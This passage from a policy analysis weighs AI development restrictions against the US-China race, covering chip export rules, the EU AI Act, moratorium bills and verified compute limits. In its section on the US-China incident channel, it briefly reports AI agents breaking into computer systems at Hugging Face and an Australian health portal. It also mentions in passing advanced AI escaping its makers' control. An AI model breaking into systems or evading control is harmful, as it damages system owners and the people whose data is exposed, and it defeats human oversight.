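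The rule may also be vulnerable in court because the Remote Access Security Act, which Commerce itself had supported, has not become law (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than the difference in chips would suggest. On the widely used Arena leaderboard, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the top American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025). The 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index puts the gap at 2.7 percentage points, according to the web page *US vs China*. If the two figures were calculated in the same way, China has stopped catching up on this measure.

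The web page exaggerates the convergence by describing 2.7 points as a fall from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in 2023. The comparison appears to mix votes with exam scores, because Abiri gives 17.5 as the gap at the end of 2023 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The MMLU gap was down to 0.3 points a year later, but exam gaps shrink once the best models get nearly everything right, and the exam can then no longer separate them.

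A different weakness of votes is that people may like two models' answers equally even if only one of the models could complete a week of difficult programming. We also can't tell from a gap in percentage points how many months the follower needs to close it.

Chinese models can also gain users without overtaking American ones. Many are open-weight, so anyone can run them. Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick (2026) report in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that at least 16 providers based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. Blocking American data centres would do little to stop this. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers care more about efficiency, adoption and robotics than about having the most capable model.

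### What a slower leader does to its followers

A follower can manage with fewer chips partly because it doesn't have to discover everything itself. It can read the leaders' papers, hire people who have worked for them, and study or adapt any models they publish. It can also train its own model on a better model's answers, a technique called distillation. Even if a leader publishes nothing, its products show rivals what is possible.

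The cost of matching an AI model also falls quickly after the first success. Abiri reports that training a model as good as GPT-3, an early OpenAI system, cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 in 2022. DeepSeek reportedly spent about $6 million training a model comparable to one of OpenAI's best in January 2025, when American competitors were spending roughly $100 million, although the model's full development cost was probably much higher.

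So slowing the leader may slow the follower too. Suppose a Chinese developer is four months behind an American one, with progress measured in months at the American developer's speed before a restriction. When the restriction begins, the American developer is at 0 and the Chinese one is at −4. The table shows where they stand a year later.

| American developer's speed | American developer | Follower that only copies | Follower that copies, then innovates at half speed | Follower that innovates independently |
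|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 12 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Half speed | 6 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Complete halt | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 |

A follower that only copies can never overtake the leader. If the leader works at half speed, this follower ends the year at 4 instead of 8 and is still four months behind by the calendar. If the leader stops, the follower catches up after four months and then has nothing left to copy. A follower that can advance without copying overtakes a half-speed leader after eight months and a halted one after four.

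China is probably closest to the middle case. Chinese developers copy a great deal, but DeepSeek's efficient training methods were partly its own. A follower like this stays behind a leader that slows to half speed but overtakes one that stops. A year-long halt therefore puts the lead at much greater risk than a rule that slows development.

The table leaves out the ways a slowed leader can recover. The leader can copy its rivals, and Chinese developers publish many of their methods. A moratorium on data centres would also leave American researchers free to look for better methods using the computers they already have.

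State pauses would cause a much shorter delay than either kind of slowdown in the table. In Rystad Energy's scenario of longer pauses, the United States is 7 gigawatts short at the end of 2029, or about three months of construction at the pace the firm expects. Even if progress depended entirely on new capacity and China copied nothing, the United States would keep about one month of a four-month lead.

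### Why some Chinese analysts fear the American backlash

Many people in Beijing are worried by American voters' opposition to AI, rather than pleased that it might give China the lead, according to an Economist column of December 2026 reprinted in Hindustan Times as *China fears being caught in the crossfire of American politics*. The analysts it describes expect American politicians who slow their own companies to try to slow Chinese ones too, because otherwise opponents would accuse them of handing China a victory.

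China's officials say publicly that the country doesn't want American chips, but analysts privately told the magazine that Chinese AI companies would suffer badly without them, whether the chips were in China or in data centres elsewhere in Asia. A backlash would also hurt the Chinese manufacturers that sell parts to American data centres. Few of the experts expected the two governments to agree on limits.

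The column doesn't name its sources, so readers can't tell how widely these views are held. Tencent's public warning supports the part about chips. The political prediction also has some support. Sunnucks reports that Democrats who are about to control Congress have joined conservative critics of China in seeking tighter chip controls. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez moratorium bill includes an export ban.

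The November rule is weaker evidence for the prediction than its timing suggests. It followed suspicions that a Singapore company had diverted Nvidia chips to China, and the Trump administration wrote it while still urging Americans to accept data centres. The rule shows that Washington can greatly hinder Chinese developers, but not that public opposition to AI leads it to do so.

The United States has also loosened its export controls. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to get licences for some chip sales to China. But it capped shipments of each product to China at half the number sent to customers in the United States, according to the Federal Register. If a moratorium cut American orders for a chip from 1 million to 600,000, the most China could buy would fall from 500,000 to 300,000.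 Nvidia would then have unsold chips and a strong reason to lobby for a higher cap. For now, Nvidia says it has stopped shipping such chips to China.

The official Chinese view is that tighter controls could eventually help China by forcing it to build its own industry. Beijing has at times acted as though it believes this. In 2025 its regulators banned purchases of two weakened Nvidia chips, apparently to promote domestic ones, according to the Institute for Progress. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) reports that Huawei expected its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026. Some training runs now use Chinese chips, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*.

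*Escape Velocity*, a consultancy report from Futurum, predicts that China will become independent in AI processors by 2027 or 2028. It puts Huawei's chip revenue at $4.73 billion for the last quarter of 2025. That would be 63% of the figure Tom's Hardware gives for the whole year, so one of the two is probably wrong or counts different products. Revenue is also a poor measure of whether China has enough chips, because customers who can't buy Nvidia's products will buy Huawei's even if they are worse.

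Both views may be right, but about different periods. Export controls leave Chinese developers short of compute now, while the captive market the controls create for Huawei may fund better chips in the 2030s. Analysts quoted in The Economist fear the 2030s would be too late, given how fast AI is advancing. During an American moratorium of a year or two, the current shortage would matter more than the eventual recovery.

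### Abiri's case against giving up regulation

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues against the idea that a country should put off regulating AI until it has won the race. He calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and shows that American companies have often appealed to it. In 2025, for example, OpenAI told the White House that state rules could undermine national security. Anthropic warned in the same consultation that developers might have to move overseas if the United States didn't provide enough energy.

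Abiri rejects three claims that he says must all be true for sacrificing regulation for speed to make sense: that moving faster produces a lasting lead, that regulation slows developers enough to matter, and that developing advanced AI first adds more security than rushing takes away.

On the first point, he cites how quickly Chinese models caught up even though the United States had about ten times as much AI infrastructure. On the second, he argues that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and encourage invention, as environmental standards did for carmakers. On the third, he argues that unregulated AI would soon give every country's enemies better tools for cyber-attacks and propaganda, and later for biological weapons. In the long run, he expects that countries racing each other will deploy systems nobody can control.

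The strongest reply to the first point is that a lead of a few months might still be decisive. If AI systems become able to do most AI research, the first developer to have them could make advances faster than its rivals can copy them. A short lead is also easy to lose, so Abiri's evidence that China is close behind gives supporters of the race another reason to hurry. His figures also end in early 2025. If the American lead on Arena has stopped shrinking since then, the chip shortage may be making that lead more durable than he expected.

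Abiri's second point holds for only some restrictions. Safety tests, disclosure duties and licences might delay a developer only slightly, but a moratorium on new data centres would do harm however well its paperwork was designed. Abiri defends regulation, but his article gives little support to a complete halt.

### Grace's case for considering a slowdown

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, argues in her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people who fear a catastrophe from AI have dismissed slowing it down too quickly. She points out that societies have often held back technologies that looked valuable, including nuclear power, human cloning and geoengineering. Slowing down can also mean many things short of a worldwide ban, such as publishing less or moving researchers to safer work.

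She questions whether AI is an arms race. In an ordinary arms race, each side does better by building the weapon, whatever the other side does. But if an advanced AI would probably escape its makers' control, a country would gain nothing by building it first, and one that understood this would have no reason to race even if its rival did. In cases between these two, the right choice depends on how much safer one side is than the other and how much danger the extra speed creates.

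But each government acts on its own estimate of the danger. If Beijing thinks the risk of losing control is small, it will see an ordinary arms race and keep building, even if American fears are well founded. Some of Grace's precedents also involved little military rivalry. The American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, by contrast, grew for decades despite public opposition because each government feared falling behind.

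Another reply is that a careful leader should save its lead for later. A developer four months ahead can stop for about that long to test a dangerous system before a rival catches up. If an early moratorium uses up those months on systems that aren't very dangerous, the developer won't have them when they matter most. This assumes that the leader would stop, even though stopping would be expensive and its rivals would be closing in.

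### The size of the lead and the danger of losing it

People who fear a relative shift usually assume that the American lead is small enough to lose but would last if America kept going, and that a Chinese lead would be hard to reverse. Abiri assumes that any lead lasts only months, so losing one would do limited harm. Grace thinks the size of the lead matters less because the main danger comes from the technology, whoever builds it.

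Suppose a slowdown cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by 3 percentage points but raised the chance of China taking the lead by 10 points. The slowdown would be worthwhile if the catastrophe were more than 3.3 times as bad as a Chinese lead. Someone who fears human extinction would easily accept that trade, while someone who thinks AI is fairly safe would expect a reduction in risk closer to zero and reject the slowdown.

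The 10-point figure would be lower if the politicians who slowed American developers also cut off China's access to American chips, as the analysts in Beijing expect. It would be higher if a moratorium left Nvidia with unsold chips and Washington let the company sell them to China.

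## Can restrictions be exported instead of evaded?

A country that restricts AI can try to extend the restriction abroad. It can require foreign developers to follow its rules to sell in its market, or it can withhold something they need, such as chips. It can also negotiate with rival governments to get them to accept the same limits. If any of these methods worked well enough, the restriction would also reduce frontier development abroad, and the leakage rate would be negative.

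### When one market's rules spread

After the EU required phones to have USB-C charging ports, Apple put them in its iPhones worldwide. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this the Brussels effect, in which a large market's rules spread to other countries because firms adopt them worldwide.

She argues that it depends on five conditions. The regulator needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules and the political will to make them strict. The rules must also apply to "inelastic" targets, which can't easily move elsewhere, such as most consumers. Finally, making a single version of the product for all countries must cost less than making several.

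Rules on selling AI models meet these conditions much better than rules on training them or building data centres. The table compares the two kinds of rule for the EU.

| Condition | Rule on selling models in the EU | Limit on training or building in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Large market | About 450 million mostly well-off people | Under 5% of the world's computing power |
| Capacity to enforce | Fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide revenue | Inspectors can visit European sites but not foreign ones |
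| Strict rules | Broader than any US state law on frontier AI | A ban would be strict, but only inside Europe |
| Inelastic targets | The customers stay in Europe | Developers can build elsewhere |
| Hard to divide | Depends on what the rule requires | Easy to divide, since each site is separate |

A rule about selling can affect how a foreign developer trains its models. The EU's AI Act requires anyone who sells a general-purpose model in Europe to have a policy for respecting EU copyright law, even if the model was trained in Texas. But a developer can avoid this requirement by giving up its European customers. It could avoid a limit on building in Europe without losing those customers, by building elsewhere.

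Whether companies apply a sales rule worldwide depends largely on the last condition. Suppose the EU requires a safety test that costs $20 million. A developer only has to test the model once, so customers everywhere get a tested model at no extra cost. Now suppose the EU bans a feature that earns the developer $200 million a year in other countries, and a separate European version would cost $10 million a year. The developer will remove the feature in Europe and keep it everywhere else.

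*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) was the first detailed attempt to apply Bradford's theory to AI. It distinguished a *de facto* effect, in which companies change their products abroad, from a *de jure* effect, in which other governments copy the law, and tentatively concluded that both were likely for parts of the EU's rules. According to the paper, the *de facto* effect was most likely for large American technology companies whose products the EU's AI Act would class as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants. But the paper predates ChatGPT and the EU's final rules for general-purpose models, so its forecast is a better guide to hiring software than to frontier AI.

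### The AI Act so far

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Developers have to document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. One way developers can show that they comply is by following a voluntary code of practice.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, the leading French developer, signed the code that summer. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign and said the code went further than the Act. None of the big Chinese developers was among the first signatories. Companies that don't sign still have to obey the Act if they sell in Europe.

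So most of the leading American developers accepted European rules rather than leave a rich market, as Bradford's theory predicts. However, the rules didn't require much that was new. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks before the Act became law, and there is little clear evidence that the Act changed how frontier developers work worldwide.

Other governments have adopted similar rules, but it is hard to tell who copied whom. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares six American state bills, the code's safety chapter, a proposal by Anthropic and the commitments that 20 AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Under all nine, developers are supposed to write and publish a safety framework, and to assess and reduce their models' risks. Most of the state bills that became law were modest and matched what companies already did, while the toughest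 proposals failed. Companies may therefore have influenced the laws more than the EU influenced the laws or the companies.

The broader parts of the EU's approach have spread less. CSIS finds that the EU covers more models than any American state law and more kinds of risk, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. The state bills reserve "catastrophic" for events such as more than 50 to 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. If American legislators had been copying the EU, they would probably have adopted more of its broader list.

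Some companies have temporarily kept AI products out of Europe. In 2024 Apple held back its new AI features there, and most of them arrived the following spring. Meta delayed its AI assistant, and the licence for its open-weight Llama models did not let European companies use the versions that handle images. Most of these disputes were over laws other than the AI Act. Apple blamed an EU competition law, the Digital Markets Act, and Meta's main dispute was with privacy regulators over training on Europeans' posts. Still, the delays show that companies can divide AI products by region, which weakens the Brussels effect.

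The EU has also retreated. The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed most of them to December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as machinery to August 2028. The European Commission, which proposed the delay in November 2025, said that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. It was also under pressure from companies and from the Trump administration, which had repeatedly attacked the EU's technology laws. In July 2025, the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and ASML, had asked for a two-year pause because they feared the rules would make Europe less competitive.

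In this case, fear of falling behind helped weaken a rule before it took effect. But the EU did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, and in August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine their developers. Pressure from competitors has so far delayed the EU's rules on uses of AI more than its rules on frontier models.

### A game between governments and companies

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe AI regulation as a game in which the players take turns. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies then decide whether to comply or evade. If they evade, the government can tolerate it or enforce the rules more strictly, for example by applying them to what companies do abroad. A company that finds this too burdensome can leave the market, as Google did in China rather than obey censorship laws. A country can therefore end up with no regulation, compliance,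 partial evasion or company withdrawal.

When many governments act at the same time, they also compete for investment, and companies can play them off against each other. The paper predicts one of four outcomes for the world as a whole.

| Outcome | What happens | Example or parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Countries keep different rules and accept some evasion | Stricter consumer protection in the EU than in the United States |
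| International harmonisation | Governments agree on similar rules | Reviews of international mergers |
| Unilateral imposition | Companies follow one large market's rules everywhere | USB-C chargers |
| Global fragmentation | Companies make separate products or abandon markets | China's controls on data and foreign AI |

They think a global agreement and a Brussels effect are both unlikely in the short to medium term, because governments now see AI as a matter of power and security. They expect countries to insist on their own rules for things like compute and training data, and to cooperate selectively with allies. *AI regulation* (Lancieri 2025), the academic version of the argument, presents this as a trade-off in which letting rules differ more gives companies more room to exploit the differences, but closing the gaps country by country splits the market.

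The EU's experience since then mostly fits this forecast, but one piece of evidence has changed. When Lancieri and colleagues wrote their summary, Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which they took as a sign that the United States was siding with its AI industry. Congress dropped the ban, and California, New York and Illinois have since approved laws on frontier models.

Their account also gives voters only a small role, since governments in it pursue either national interests or the interests of companies that have captured them. The American moratoriums of 2026 came from voters and local politicians who opposed both the companies and the president, so what governments do may be harder to predict than it is in the model.

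In *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, published by the United Nations University, the university's head, Tshilidzi Marwala, warns that developers who find one country's safety audits too burdensome might move their work to a country with fewer. Avoiding safety rules could then become a competitive advantage, he argues, though he gives no example of a developer that has moved for this reason. He proposes that countries recognise each other's safety standards and admit only models with "governance passports", which are records of how developers trained and tested the models that auditors can check.

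### Certifying countries

A passport for each model would require governments to trust foreign auditors. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes certifying whole countries instead. An International AI Organization would set minimum safety standards and check whether each country's regulators enforced them. Companies would deal only with their own country's regulators, so countries with leading developers would not have to show their secrets to foreign inspectors.

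Certification would matter because members would ban imports of goods made with AI in uncertified countries, and could stop exporting AI chips to those countries. The import ban resembles the EU's carbon border charge, which also applies a domestic standard to foreign producers, but it would keep the goods out instead of charging a fee on them.

Trade sanctions usually fail because each country is tempted to let others enforce them while it goes on trading. Trager and colleagues would give each member a selfish reason to enforce the rules by making enforcement a condition of certification. For example, if Malaysia kept buying AI services from an uncertified country, it could lose its own certificate, and with it access to chips and foreign customers.

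Aviation already works partly like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards, and the United States checks whether other countries' regulators enforce them. When American officials downgraded Mexico's safety rating in 2021, Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States for more than two years, until Mexico fixed the problems.

Such a system needs most of the large markets to join, along with the few countries that make advanced chips and the equipment for them. It could start with a small group and grow. But it would be hard to use against a powerful country. The Financial Action Task Force, another model for the proposal, checks countries' controls on money laundering. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not blacklist the country in the next two years, despite Ukraine's repeated requests. Members of an AI organisation would find it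 even harder to decertify the United States, which holds most of the world's AI compute.

China could also stay out, because it has a huge domestic market and exports goods that many countries would not want to give up. Customs officers would struggle to enforce an import ban anyway, because a car part looks the same whether or not an uncertified AI model helped to design it. The proposal covers only civilian AI, so a government could avoid the rules by putting a frontier project under its army.

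### The export ban in the moratorium bill

The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill uses one part of this design by making chip exports conditional on comparable rules. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) presents the export ban as a way to stop a global race to eliminate jobs first or "build an AI that destroys the planet". The bill would not need any foreign government's consent, because the United States already controls exports of advanced chips.

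The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) sets very demanding conditions for exports. Section 4 would require the Commerce Department to prohibit exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for large-scale AI to any country without laws "comparable" to those that would end the American moratorium. Among other things, those laws would have to require approval of AI products before release, give the public a share of the profits, deny data centres subsidies and require them to create union jobs.

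No country has laws like that. The EU's AI Act does not require government approval before a general-purpose model goes on sale, and it does nothing to share AI companies' profits. The United States lacks such laws too, and the moratorium is meant to make Congress pass them. Because the export ban would begin on the day the bill became law, it would at first apply to practically every country, including close allies. The bill has no list of exempt countries and gives Commerce no power to grant exceptions.

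The bill's export test is whether a country has comparable laws, not whether it has stopped building data centres. If Canada passed such laws before Congress did, American companies could sell chips to Canadian data centres while still unable to build at home. That might encourage other countries to adopt the rules, which is what the sponsors want, but it would also make Canada the best place for American developers to expand.

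The ban has gaps too. It covers hardware for use in AI data centres or in large-scale training and deployment. It would not cover chipmaking machines, because chip factories use them for neither purpose, so only existing controls would slow foreign manufacturers who wanted to replace American chips. The bill also leaves foreign companies free to rent capacity in existing data centres.

In the short run, a ban this broad would slow frontier AI almost everywhere because rivals depend heavily on the same chips. In the longer run, it would give every government a reason to find another supplier. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would have to help Washington stop that, even though the ban would apply to them too. American chipmakers would lose nearly all their sales to new AI data centres at once, at home and abroad, and would lobby hard for exemptions.

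The bill is not close to becoming law. WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), an Associated Press story, described it as unlikely to advance in either chamber. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the companion bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), in June with nine cosponsors. Both versions expire when the current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them in the next one.

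### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Sanders himself answered the question about China by saying that the two countries should agree on limits. Their talks so far have covered accidents and military use, but not slowing development.

In September 2026, after Xi Jinping visited Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two official statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue was due to meet by November.

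Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, EconoTimes, 2026).

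Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip rules. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported Xi as saying more generally that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

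BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) goes further and reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Other coverage does not support this. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes a promise of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. "Minimum guardrails" may be a loose description of the human-control agreement.

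Even that agreement is a smaller advance than it sounds. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi had already agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The new version covers far more decisions, but it rests only on one side's oral report, and neither government has explained how the other could check its compliance.

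The incident channel is more practical. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country would be a likely reason to use it. Agents built on OpenAI's models have already broken into systems at the American company Hugging Face and, according to the Australian government, a health data portal in Australia. Triolo said each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. The channel could fail if a company hid an accident, or if a government kept quiet because a warning would reveal what its systems could do.

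None of this limits how much either country can build. Bessent said the two countries' competition for AI supremacy would not affect the military agreement, and that American developers needed to keep their lead. At a summit in Shenzhen that week, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's modest results might be close to the most the two countries could achieve together, because China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up. The two leaders were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

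### What a verified limit would need

Some heads of AI companies say they would accept a slowdown if their rivals did too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were also pausing, according to the findings in the U.S. Senate bill. That would be difficult to know, so the agreement would have to let each government check on the other.

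*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes how this might work and how governments could lose the chance to do it. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that wants governments to halt frontier development. In his plan, governments would ban training runs above a compute limit, gather all large clusters of AI chips into data centres that inspectors could monitor, track new chips from factory to destination, and restrict research into getting around the limit. People could keep using existing models.

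The United States and China would have to agree first and then bring in their allies. Most AI chips are in a fairly small number of large data centres and only a few factories make them, so monitoring looks possible today. The two governments would still have to let inspectors into military sites. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear weapons under the START treaties, despite deep distrust. Chips would be harder to inspect than missiles, which can be counted, because the same chip can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions. If nobody trusted the monitoring devices, Barnett suggests, the last resort would be to switch the chips off and let the other side confirm it. That would also stop people from using existing models, so both countries would give up far more under the agreement.

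Better training methods would steadily weaken the limit. By the estimates he cites, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today, in two years a developer could train the same model on about 11,000 chips at the slow end of that range, or on fewer than 30 at the fast end, which anyone could hide. How long the limit would work therefore depends heavily on the true rate, which the estimates leave very uncertain. The plan restricts research as well as chips to slow these improvements, but that restriction could itself push researchers to countries that refused to take part.

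An agreement could also come too late. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it may take only a few. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, nobody can prove to a rival government that every copy of the weights is gone. Governments that expect an agreement may buy extra chips and hide them, so merely proposing a limit could temporarily speed up the accumulation of chips.

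The spread of compute to more countries makes restrictions harder to export, even if each country's share stays small. If countries outside an agreement held just 2% of the AI Index's 17.1 million H100-equivalents, they would have about 340,000, more than a leading cluster of 200,000. If the total grew 3.3-fold in a year and their share stayed at 2%, they would have about 1.1 million. So even with an American share of 72%, an agreement between the United States and China might not be enough.

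Public opposition could add to this problem. If American moratoriums pushed new data centres into twenty other countries, twenty more governments would have to admit inspectors before a limit on training could work. The problem would be smaller if American companies kept control of the sites, because the US government would know where the chips were and could put pressure on the owners. Chips sold outright to many small buyers would be much harder to find.

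Barnett therefore recommends that governments limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips and promote renting computing power from large, easily tracked data centres instead. But the American rule of November 2026 restricts rentals, which gives Chinese companies more reason to smuggle chips and install them where American officials can't see them.
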